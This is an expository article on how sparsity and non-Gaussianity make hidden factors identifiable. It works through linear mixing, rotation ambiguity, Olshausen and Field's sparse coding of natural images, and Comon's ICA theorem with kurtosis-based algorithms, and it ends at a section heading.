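# Sparsity as the assumption that identifies hidden factors, from sparse coding and independent component analysis to deep networks

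## What it means for a representation to be identified, and what sparsity can add

Researchers in statistics, neuroscience and machine learning often explain measurements by hidden causes, which statisticians call sources or latent factors. A microphone picks up several voices at once, the activity of a gene reflects several biological processes, and the pixels of a photograph depend on the objects in view and the light falling on them. A representation is a list of numbers computed from such a measurement. Ideally, each number varies with one hidden cause.

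Many different representations usually fit the same data equally well, so a learning method needs a further assumption to single one out. One such assumption is sparsity, meaning that most of the quantities in some set are zero or close to it. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1947 that a scientifically meaningful account of psychological measurements should have a sparse pattern, in which many of the measurements each depend on only a few underlying variables (recounted in Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Vintage Rotation*). Neuroscientists applied sparsity to natural images in the 1990s, and researchers now apply it to the internal activity of language models. Whether sparsity picks out the right causes depends on which quantities are sparse and on what counts as right.

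### The linear model and its ambiguities

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the simplest case with two people speaking in a room that contains two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The weights depend on the distances between speakers and microphones. In matrix notation, the mixture is x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the sources (the voices) and A the weights, known as the mixing matrix. If we knew A, we could invert it and compute the voices, but both A and s are unknown.

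Take any invertible matrix M. Then

x = As = (AM⁻¹)(Ms),

so AM⁻¹ is another possible mixing matrix and Ms another possible set of sources, and together they reproduce every recording exactly. For instance, M could replace the two voices by their sum and their difference. The first microphone's new weights would then be (a₁₁ + a₁₂)/2 and (a₁₁ − a₁₂)/2, and its recording would not change at all. A longer recording does not help, because the equation holds at every moment.

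Some choices of M are harmless. If M reorders the sources, the same voices are recovered but numbered differently. If it doubles one source, the matching column of A halves and that voice is louder. If it flips a source's sign, the waveform is upside down. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving every source a variance of one, but the order and signs remain arbitrary.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model with parameters θ as identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. Formally, if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every x, then θ₁ = θ₂. A biased coin with an unknown probability of heads satisfies the definition, since enough tosses reveal the probability. In their counterexample, a computer simulates a coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with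 mean μ and standard deviation σ and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 2 from μ = 2, σ = 4.

For the linear model, the useful form of identifiability is slightly weaker. The mixing matrix is identifiable up to permutation, sign and scale if any two mixing matrices that produce the same distribution of x differ only in the order, sign and length of their columns. This depends on the model and its assumptions, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable matrix identifiable.

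### The rotation problem

Suppose the sources are uncorrelated and each has variance one. This rules out many choices of M but still allows any rotation. The covariance matrix of the recordings is now AAᵀ, and replacing A by AU, where U is a rotation, leaves it unchanged because AUUᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The covariance therefore cannot determine A. Counting unknowns also shows this, since with ten sources and ten measurements the mixing matrix A has 100 entries, while the covariance matrix has only 55 distinct ones.

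For Gaussian sources the covariance is all there is. Two independent Gaussian sources of variance one have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of such data is a round cloud. Turn it by any angle and the two new coordinates are again independent Gaussians of variance one, so nothing in the data favours one pair of axes over another. Independent sources with other distributions lack this symmetry, and independent component analysis (ICA) exploits that, for instance through kurtosis, although independence ceases to be enough once the mixing can be an arbitrary nonlinear function.

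The representations that deep networks learn can also differ partly by a rotation. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier. When they matched the two copies coordinate by coordinate, the average error was 0.382 of the diameter of the representation space. When they allowed the whole space to rotate and rescale, the error fell to 0.206, so much of the disagreement came from the choice of axes.

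The same researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on Shapes3D, a set of simple synthetic images with known factors. Its representation scored 0.99 for how completely it captured the factors, but 0.34 for how far each coordinate encoded a single factor. Applying ICA to the representation raised the second score to 0.79 and left the first unchanged. The representation already contained the information about the factors, but its coordinates mixed them together. On MPI3D, which consists of real images of a robotics setup, ICA helped much less, raising the single-factor score from 0.42 to 0.44.

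### How a sparsity penalty chooses axes

Two common measures of sparsity are the L0 and L1 norms. The L0 norm of a vector s, written ‖s‖₀, is the number of its nonzero entries. The L1 norm, ‖s‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The vector (3, 0, −1) has an L0 norm of 2 and an L1 norm of 4. A sparsity penalty adds one of these norms to the quantity that training minimises, so among solutions that fit equally well, the one with the smaller norm gives a lower total.

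Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, describes a data set of four equally likely points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Exactly one source is active in each observation. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and stay so, with the same variances, after any rotation. The covariance matrix therefore contains no information about the original axes, but the norms do.

| Rotation | Where (1, 0) lands | L0 norm | L1 norm |
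|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1° | (1.00, 0.02) | 2 | 1.02 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1.41 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The other three points behave the same way. At an angle θ, the L1 norm of each point is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is smallest at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Those four solutions differ only in the order and signs of the sources, so minimising the L1 norm recovers the original axes up to these harmless ambiguities. This does not require the sources to be independent, and here they are dependent, because whenever one is active the other is zero.

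The table also shows why practitioners often use L1 as a substitute for L0. The L0 norm jumps to 2 at the slightest rotation and stays there, so an optimiser has no slope to follow, while the L1 norm falls smoothly towards the right answer. But halving every source and doubling every column of A halves the L1 norm without making the sources any sparser, so a method that penalises L1 must also fix the length of the columns or the variance of the sources.

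The penalty works here because the data are sparse along some pair of axes. For two Gaussian sources of variance one, the average L1 norm is about 1.60 at every angle, so minimising it does not select any axes. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) similarly shows that an L1 penalty cannot determine the axes when activity is spread evenly around a circle, although it does select particular angles when the data consist of a few equally spaced points.

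A sparsity penalty can also select the wrong axes, because it returns an answer even when its assumption about how the data arose is false. Suppose there are two sources, each an independent coin flip with values +1 and −1. The data then sit at the four corners of a square, where the L1 norm is 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the corners lie on the new axes and their L1 norm falls to about 1.41. The penalty therefore selects the rotated axes, each of which mixes the two sources equally.

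### Unique, correct and nameable

If a method yields a single answer, up to order, sign and scale, it is easy to confuse three claims about that answer: that it is unique, that it matches the factors that produced the data, and that those factors are concepts a person would name.

A method can return a unique answer that matches none of the hidden factors. Hyvärinen and Oja mix two independent sources using a matrix with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), so one source moves the data along a line at 45 degrees to the horizontal and the other along a line at about 18 degrees. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance. On any large sample of this data, that direction is at about 30 degrees, so it matches neither source.

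Nelson and colleagues call consistency across runs statistical identifiability, and agreement with the true factors structural identifiability. If every run recovers the true factors, the runs must also agree with one another. Agreement across runs implies that they have recovered the true factors only under an assumption about how the data were generated. In their theorem, the assumption is that independent, non-Gaussian factors generated the data through a smooth map that roughly preserves distances.

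The two claims differ in how testable they are. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out that nobody can score the recovery of true concepts without knowing what they are, while anyone can train a model twice and compare the results, a test that sparse autoencoders often fail. Disagreement between runs is enough to rule out reliable recovery, but agreement is much weaker evidence for it, as the PCA example shows.

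A theorem about x = As cannot by itself establish whether a person would have a name for the factor, because the equation does not refer to human vocabulary. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, note that the factors found by PCA are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. They add that "meaningful" has no formal definition, and that even "size" might refer to the size of a physical object, a computer file or a population. To tie a factor to a concept, researchers use information from outside the model, such as labels or a record of which experiment produced which observation.

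A readable label also does not show that a factor is unique. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about sparse autoencoders in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, citing evidence that automatic interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. They also discuss a method that learns from pairs of samples that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method will not separate them, even though people have familiar words for both. A model may also represent structure that people have no word for yet.

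### Where sparsity can enter

Gene expression, one of Moran and Aragam's examples, gives a concrete picture of the options. Let x be the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, and s the strength of a much smaller number of biological processes. A modeller might assume any of the following:

- Only a few processes run in any one cell, so most source activities are zero in a given observation.
- Each process affects only a few genes, so most connections in the mixing matrix are zero.
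- Only a few processes change from one moment to the next, or after an experimenter disables a gene.
- Predicting any single outcome, such as the response to a drug, takes only a few of the processes.

An engineer can also impose sparsity on a neural network by training it so that few of its activations or weights are nonzero. This constrains the model, and the constraint may or may not correspond to anything sparse in the data.

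The choice matters because penalising connections can identify sources that penalising activity cannot. If two Gaussian sources each reach only one microphone, penalising their activity does not help, as the constant average of 1.60 showed. But the true mixing matrix has two nonzero entries, and after a rotation of 45 degrees it has four, so counting connections does distinguish the original axes. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the pattern of connections, minimising the L0 norm of A identifies A up to the order and signs of its columns.

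The choice of sparsity measure also matters. Cui and colleagues show that the true sparse matrix is often not the optimum for many traditional smooth criteria, including the widely used varimax rotation. In those cases, a search that starts at the true matrix moves away from it by an amount that no one can estimate from the data.

### Units, polysemanticity and superposition

In a neural network, the analogue of a microphone is a unit, which is a single neuron or channel. For example, each of the 512 neurons in the middle layer of the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is a unit. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. One example, cited in the same paper, is a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

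A rotation alone can make units polysemantic. In the four-point example, a 45-degree rotation makes each coordinate respond to both sources, even though there are as many coordinates as sources. Superposition is another possible cause. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features of its input than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues report that, in earlier work on toy models, superposition can arise in ordinary training when the features are sparse.

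Two units could represent three features using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the units' values are (1, 0). The dot products of this vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct answer. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and both units are zero, as when no feature is active. The mixing matrix A here has two rows and three columns, so it has no inverse. Even someone who knew A exactly could not compute s from x without a further assumption about s, such as that few of its entries are nonzero.

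## Sparse coding of natural images

In the example with three features and two units, a person who knows the three directions still needs sparsity to infer the strengths. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used sparsity to learn the directions as well, from photographs of natural scenes. They wanted to explain why simple cells, a type of neuron in the first visual area of the cortex (V1), have receptive fields that are localized (each cell responds to a small region of the image), oriented (it prefers edges or bars at a certain angle), and bandpass (it responds to a limited range between coarse and fine detail). Earlier learning algorithms had not produced a complete set of filters with all three properties.

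### The cost function

Olshausen and Field cut photographs into small square patches and modelled each patch I as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

They called the patterns φᵢ basis functions. Other researchers call each pattern an atom, the whole set a dictionary, and the coefficients aᵢ the code. This is the model x = As again, where x holds the pixels, the columns of A are the atoms, and s holds the coefficients. All patches share one dictionary, but each has its own code.

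The algorithm looks for the atoms and coefficients that minimise

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second charges a price for activity, with σ setting the scale of the coefficients and λ setting how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties S and got similar results with all of them. Each penalty charges less for a code with one active coefficient than for a code of the same length that spreads its activity over two:

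| S(x) | Cost of (1, 0) | Cost of (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 1 | 1.41 |
| log(1 + x²) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| −exp(−x²) | −1.37 | −1.21 |

### Two nested loops

For each patch, an inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients. Up to constant factors, each coefficient changes at the rate

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until it settles. Here bᵢ is the dot product of the patch with atom i, so an atom that resembles the patch becomes active. Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of atoms i and j, and the second term subtracts whatever the active atoms already account for. Two similar atoms therefore compete to explain the same edge. The third term pulls every coefficient towards zero, and weak coefficients lose proportionally more than strong ones.

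An outer loop then improves the dictionary. Its rule is

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩,

where Î is the reconstructed patch, η is a small step size and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. If the reconstruction is too dark at some pixel whenever atom i has a positive coefficient, the rule brightens that pixel of the atom. Since the inner loop has already suppressed the weak coefficients, the atoms learn from the errors that this suppression causes. They gradually become patterns that can rebuild the patches with few coefficients.

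The penalty also needs a fixed scale, as L1 did in the linear model, so Olshausen and Field adjusted each atom's length to keep the coefficients' variances equal.

### The penalty as a prior

The cost also has a probabilistic reading, which Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, worked out in detail. Suppose that every patch arises in three steps: nature draws each coefficient independently from a distribution proportional to exp(−βS(a)), adds up the atoms with those weights, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ_N² to each pixel. The joint probability of a patch and its code is then proportional to

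exp(−|I − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ|² / 2σ_N²) × Πᵢ exp(−βS(aᵢ)).

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ_N² gives the cost E, apart from a constant, with σ = 1 and λ = 2σ_N²β. The inner loop therefore finds the most probable code for the patch. The penalty is a sum over coefficients because the prior is a product, so the model assumes that the sources are independent as well as sparse.

In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) matched the penalties to priors. The penalty |x| corresponds to a distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, and log(1 + x²) to the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. They knew of no precedent for the distribution corresponding to −exp(−x²). That distribution's curve levels off at a positive value for large |x|, so it is a prior only in a loose sense.

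The learning rule approximates maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a dictionary is an average over all the codes that could have produced each patch, weighted by the prior, and this integral is intractable. The algorithm replaces the integral with the value of the integrand at the single best code, which Olshausen justifies by assuming that the noise is small. With no noise and as many atoms as dimensions, the integral can be solved exactly, and maximum likelihood becomes a form of ICA.

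### What the algorithm learned

Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on synthetic images whose sources they knew. They built the first set from single pixels whose activities were independent and exponentially distributed. They built the second from gratings, striped patterns that fill the whole image, and the third from overlapping, non-orthogonal Gabor functions, small striped patterns that fade out at the edges. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the true components in all three cases. Its recovery of pixels and gratings also shows that it does not produce small oriented patterns regardless of its input.

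The main experiment used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Coarse patterns account for most of the variance in such images and would dominate the squared error, so the researchers first whitened the images, filtering them to even out the power at different spatial frequencies. The filter also suppressed the finest detail. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, updating the dictionary after every 100 patches. The dictionary stabilised after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

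The vast majority of the learned atoms were localized, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. Only the atoms for the coarsest detail were not localized, and these spread over more of the patch.

Principal components of natural image patches, by contrast, extend across the whole patch, and most resemble no known receptive field in the cortex. The first few appear oriented, but Olshausen and Field found identical-looking components in images with the same power at each frequency but random phases, which contain no edges. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not depend on how waves of different frequencies line up to form an edge.

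The companion paper illustrates this limitation with a picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field recorded the joint distribution of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, then synthesised a new image with matching statistics, but the lines disappeared. When they instead matched the joint distribution of all nine pixels in 3-by-3 blocks, the new image reproduced the local line structure, although the blocks covered a much smaller area than the pairwise measurements.

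### A random dictionary also gives a sparse code

After training, the coefficients had an entropy of 4.0 bits and a kurtosis of 20, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Kurtosis here measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a Gaussian, so 20 indicates a very sparse code. Olshausen and Field also ran the inner loop with the initial random atoms and the same penalty weight. Those coefficients had an entropy of 4.6 bits and a kurtosis of 7.0. They were already sparse because the penalty pushes weak coefficients towards zero whatever the atoms look like.

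A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If the atoms are at right angles and have length one, and the penalty is λ|a|, the inner loop has an exact solution. It moves each dot product bᵢ towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is below λ/2. If the photographs are replaced with Gaussian noise of variance one and λ is 2, about 68% of the coefficients become exactly zero, and the kurtosis rises from zero to about 8.9. The noise has no sparse sources, and any rotation of the atoms would give the same figures.

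Sparse output therefore does not prove that a method has found the right dictionary. The difference between 7.0 and 20 does show that the learned atoms suit photographs much better than random ones. But even a clear improvement in sparsity does not guarantee that the atoms are the true sources, as the example of the two coin flips showed.

### More atoms than dimensions

An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the data have dimensions, so many different codes reconstruct the same patch exactly. The prior is therefore needed to select a code for each patch, as well as to guide the learning of the dictionary. Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997) argue in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that the extra atoms allow a better approximation to the distribution of the data.

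Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, point out that choosing a sparse code makes the code a nonlinear function of the image, even though the reconstruction is a weighted sum. Suppose we have three atoms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and choose the exact code with the smallest L1 norm. The input (1, 0) activates the first atom with strength 1, and the input (0, 1) does not activate it. If the code were linear, the combined input (1, 1) would also activate the first atom with strength 1. Instead, the sparse code uses only the third atom, with strength 1.41.

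Real simple cells also deviate weakly from linear behaviour, and Olshausen and Field propose this competition as a possible explanation. The competition makes their theory easier to test, because *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* predicts how units should interact when an animal views naturalistic images. Matching the shapes of atoms to those of receptive fields does not test these interactions.

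### Do photographs have independent sparse sources?

If the model described photographs accurately, the coefficients would be independent of one another. Olshausen acknowledged in 1996 that natural images might not have an independent linear code, and suggested a prior that includes dependence between coefficients.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, tested the assumption with ICA. Their version whitens the patches and then looks for the rotation that makes the filter outputs most independent. As a control, they whitened the patches and applied a random rotation. Both codes remove all pairwise correlations, so any difference between them comes from the choice of axes. They measured redundancy as the sum of the entropies of the separate outputs minus their joint entropy. Redundancy is zero when the outputs are independent.

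For greyscale patches of 7 by 7 pixels, random whitening lowered the redundancy by 3.13 bits per dimension compared with raw pixels. The oriented filters that ICA found lowered it by a further 0.08 bits, a gain of 2.4%. The gain was 3.2% for colour images and stayed at about 3% for larger patches. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, had already compared several decorrelating transforms on patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels and found differences of 5% or less. The extra gain from ICA was always below 2%.

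Two further tests by Eichhorn and colleagues bear more directly on whether the sources exist. In one, they shuffled each ICA output separately across patches, which preserves each output's distribution but destroys any dependence between outputs. They then converted the shuffled outputs to the randomly rotated axes. The distributions along these axes, which had been heavy-tailed, became almost Gaussian. Shuffling independent outputs would have left these distributions unchanged, so the original outputs were far from independent.

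The other test compared ICA with a model that has no preferred axes. After whitening, this model treats all directions as equally likely and describes only the length of the patch vector, using two parameters. It predicted new patches better than ICA, which fits more than 10,000 parameters to the colour patches. On greyscale images, it improved on random whitening by more than three times as much as ICA did.

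Differences in contrast can make data look sparse even when it has no sparse sources. Suppose that each patch is Gaussian noise, with the same variance in every direction, multiplied by an overall contrast that is 1 for half the patches and 3 for the rest. Every coordinate then has an excess kurtosis of about 1.9, whichever way the axes point, so a sparsity penalty cannot select any axes, just as with plain Gaussian sources. The coordinates are also dependent, because a high-contrast patch tends to make all of them large.

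Real photographs are not perfectly symmetric in this way. ICA outputs were somewhat more heavy-tailed than outputs along random axes, and this difference may be enough to select one set of filters, even if the minimum is shallow. But a theorem that the sources of an independent linear model can be identified does not apply to data that violate the model, so even a stable set of filters need not correspond to anything that produced the images.

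#### Larger gains and richer models

Other researchers have reported larger benefits. Lewicki and Olshausen found that learned dictionaries improved coding by 15–20% over traditional ones. Eichhorn and colleagues object that the images in that comparison had already passed through a bandpass filter, which removes many pairwise correlations and makes the remaining gain look larger. Lee and colleagues reported a gain of about 20% for greyscale images and over 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour data and could not reproduce the difference. They could not determine its cause, because the earlier estimation procedure was unclear.

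ICA is a restricted form of sparse coding, with no more sources than dimensions. In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki (2000) learned overcomplete sets of wavelets, which have more wavelets than dimensions. Wavelets are localized wave patterns repeated at several scales. The learned wavelets became oriented and coded images more efficiently than standard wavelets.

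A more direct reply came from Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge (2012), in *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler*. They drew samples from the possible codes for each patch instead of relying on the single best one, and learned the shape of the prior from the data. They then measured the probability that each model gave to new patches of 8 by 8 pixels, where a higher figure is better:

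| Model | Log-likelihood (bits per pixel) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.96 |
| Independent sources, as many as dimensions | 1.25 |
| Independent sources, twice as many | 1.36 |
| Independent sources, four times as many | 1.39 |
| Gaussian with variable contrast | 1.41 |
| Product of heavy-tailed filter outputs, four times as many filters | 1.49 |

Overcompleteness clearly helps, with most of the gain coming from the first doubling of the number of sources. However, a model with a single variable contrast and very few parameters does slightly better than the overcomplete models. The best model in the table also uses many filters but does not assume their outputs are independent.

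The number of sources that best fits natural images depends on the prior assumed for their coefficients. *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (Berkes, Turner and Sahani, 2007) restricted the prior to one family of heavy-tailed distributions and found that extremely sparse priors fit best, but that the best dictionary was only modestly overcomplete. Theis and colleagues also obtained a barely overcomplete dictionary with a fixed exponential prior. When they learned the prior, the model used three to four times as many atoms as dimensions, and most coefficients were close to zero with occasional large values.

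A small gain in bits may also understate the importance of oriented filters. Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge that statistics beyond pairwise correlations can be critical to what an image depicts, as they are in textures. But they doubt that ICA captures the ones that matter, because patches generated from their ICA model looked no more natural than patches generated from the random axes.

### The resemblance to visual cortex

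The learned atoms of Olshausen and Field had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of frequency, and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide. The receptive fields of simple cells have a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. The algorithm used no data from neurons, so even this approximate match shows that sparsity and accurate reconstruction are together enough to produce the main spatial features of these cells. The model did not explain other properties, including the preference of some simple cells for a direction of motion and the strongly nonlinear responses of neurons further along the visual pathway.

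Sparsity is sufficient to produce localized filters, but it may not be the only explanation for them. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) applied k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups and represents each group by its average, or centroid, to patches of small colour photographs. The centroids were sharply localized filters, very similar to those of sparse autoencoders, when the patches were whitened but not when they were raw. Coates and colleagues attribute the localized filters to the whitening.

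K-means produces such filters without assuming that each patch is a weighted sum of independent causes. But it assigns each patch to exactly one centroid, which is an extreme form of sparsity. The result therefore counts against the need for independent additive sources more than against the role of sparsity.

Even a perfect match with the cortex would not show what causes the images. A neuron could respond to edges because they help an animal recognise objects, or because such a code is efficient, even if edges are not independent sources in the scene. In a photograph, a nearby object hides whatever is behind it, but the linear model would add the contributions of the two.

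## Independent component analysis: non-Gaussian sources and the role of sparsity

Sparse coding looks for coefficients that are mostly zero, whereas independent component analysis (ICA) looks for coefficients that are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. By 1985 engineers had algorithms that could separate mixed signals but knew little about why they worked or when they would fail (Pavan and Miranda, 2018, *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*). In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between its outputs, and proved conditions under which this search recovers the original sources.

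### Comon's theorem

Suppose that x = As and that three conditions hold:

- The sources are mutually independent, and none of them is constant.
- At most one source is Gaussian.
- There are as many recordings as sources, and A is invertible.

Applying any invertible matrix W to the recordings gives outputs y = Wx. If the outputs are independent, each is a different source multiplied by a constant. The mixing matrix is therefore identifiable up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, without assuming that the sources are sparse.

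The proof depends on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. Take two weighted sums of the same independent variables:

v₁ = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ
v₂ = b₁s₁ + … + bₙsₙ

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every non-constant variable that appears in both sums, with aᵢ and bᵢ both nonzero, must be Gaussian.

Pavan and Miranda derive this from characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable s is the average of exp(iωs), viewed as a function of ω, and it determines the distribution of s completely. Let ψᵢ be the logarithm of the characteristic function of sᵢ. If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then

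Σᵢ ψᵢ(aᵢω₁ + bᵢω₂) = g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂)

for some functions g₁ and g₂. Each shared variable contributes a function of ω₁ and ω₂ together, yet the total must split into a part that depends only on ω₁ and a part that depends only on ω₂. Near the origin, only polynomials can cancel in this way. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, if the logarithm of a characteristic function is a polynomial, the variable is Gaussian or constant. (If two variables enter both sums in the same proportion, the proof first combines them into one.)

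To apply this to ICA, we scale the sources and outputs to unit variance and write M = WA, so that y = Ms. Independent outputs are uncorrelated, so M must be orthogonal (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). An orthogonal matrix either reorders the sources, possibly flipping their signs, or has at least two columns with two or more nonzero entries. In the second case, at least two sources each appear in more than one output, so they must be Gaussian. The theorem allows at most one Gaussian source, so this case is impossible.

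If several sources are Gaussian, a method can still recover the others, but the Gaussian ones remain mixed with one another unless something else, such as a sparse mixing matrix, distinguishes them. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that having at most one Gaussian source is the exact condition for identifiability only when there are at least as many recordings as sources.

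### Whitening leaves a rotation

Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the recordings, which means applying a linear map that makes them uncorrelated with variance one. Consider again the mixing matrix with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), and let the sources have variance one. The recordings have variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. One whitening map is

z₁ = 0.277x₁
z₂ = 0.901x₂ − 0.485x₁.

This map turns the two columns into (0.55, 0.83) and (0.83, −0.55), which have length one and are perpendicular. The original columns were only about 27 degrees apart. To recover the sources, an algorithm now only has to find the angle of a pair of perpendicular axes. With ten sources, whitening leaves 45 of the 100 unknowns, which describe a rotation in ten dimensions.

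Whitening assumes that the covariance comes only from the sources. Abrahamsen and Rigollet (2018) note in *Sparse Gaussian ICA* that independent noise in the recordings makes this step fragile. Noise adds its own variance, so the whitened columns are no longer exactly perpendicular, and no rotation recovers both.

### Kurtosis and the choice of axes

One way to find the remaining rotation is to measure how far each projection of the whitened data is from Gaussian. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. If two independent sources have excess kurtosis k₁ and k₂, the projection cos(t)s₁ + sin(t)s₂ has excess kurtosis

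k₁cos⁴(t) + k₂sin⁴(t).

Laplace sources, whose density has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, have an excess kurtosis of 3. Uniform sources, whose density is constant over an interval, have an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

| Angle from the true axis | Two Laplace sources | Two uniform sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | −1.20 |
| 15° | 2.63 | −1.05 |
| 30° | 1.88 | −0.75 |
| 45° | 1.50 | −0.60 |
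| 90° | 3.00 | −1.20 |

Choosing the projections with the most positive kurtosis recovers Laplace sources. For uniform sources, it gives axes at 45 degrees, where each output contains both sources equally. Minimizing an L1 penalty fails in the same way. As the axes turn from the sources to the 45-degree mixture, the average absolute value of a projection rises from 0.71 to 0.75 for Laplace sources but falls from 0.87 to 0.82 for uniform ones.

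Uniform sources nevertheless satisfy the conditions of Comon's theorem, and a method that maximises the absolute value of the kurtosis recovers them. In both columns of the table, mixing the sources moves the kurtosis towards zero, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts. Any departure from a Gaussian shape, including sparsity, can therefore identify the sources.

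The formula also shows why the sources can still be identified when one of them is Gaussian. If s₁ is Laplace and s₂ is Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3cos⁴(t), which peaks in the direction of the Laplace source. The Gaussian source then lies along the perpendicular axis.

### How algorithms handle the sign of the kurtosis

FastICA, an algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja developed, searches for one direction w at a time. In its kurtosis version, each step replaces w with

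E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w

and rescales the result to length one. Expressed in terms of the sources, a step cubes each coordinate of w and multiplies it by the kurtosis of the corresponding source. Starting from (0.8, 0.6) with two Laplace sources, the direction moves to (0.92, 0.39) and then to (1.00, 0.07). After the third step, the second coordinate is about 0.0004. The algorithm then looks for the other source in the perpendicular direction.

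With uniform sources, every step also multiplies w by a negative number, which flips its sign but does not change the axis, so FastICA can be run without knowing in advance whether the sources are heavy-tailed or flat. It fails when the excess kurtosis is close to zero, because the update is then mostly sampling error. A source can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian, so this version of FastICA can fail on sources that Comon's theorem covers. Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers because it depends on fourth powers, so users often replace the cube in the update with a function that grows more slowly.

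Bell and Sejnowski (1995), in *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*, introduced infomax. They passed each output uᵢ through an S-shaped function g, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and adjusted W to maximise the information that the network transmits. Without noise, this amounts to maximising

log|det W| + Σᵢ E[log g′(uᵢ)].

The value is greatest when the squeezed outputs are independent and uniform, as they are when the outputs u are the sources and g is their cumulative distribution function. Bell and Sejnowski used the method to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers.

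The choice of g amounts to an assumption about the sources. The standard choice, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), is the cumulative distribution of a variable with an excess kurtosis of 1.2, so standard infomax expects heavy tails. It can tolerate the wrong amount of kurtosis but often fails when the sign is wrong. An extended version of infomax chooses between a heavy-tailed and a flat density for each output during training. It estimates

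E[sech²(u)] E[u²] − E[u tanh(u)],

which is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a Laplace source and negative for a uniform one, and picks the density accordingly. More flexible algorithms estimate the shape of each source's distribution along with the mixing matrix, at the cost of more computation.

### When sparse coding and ICA coincide

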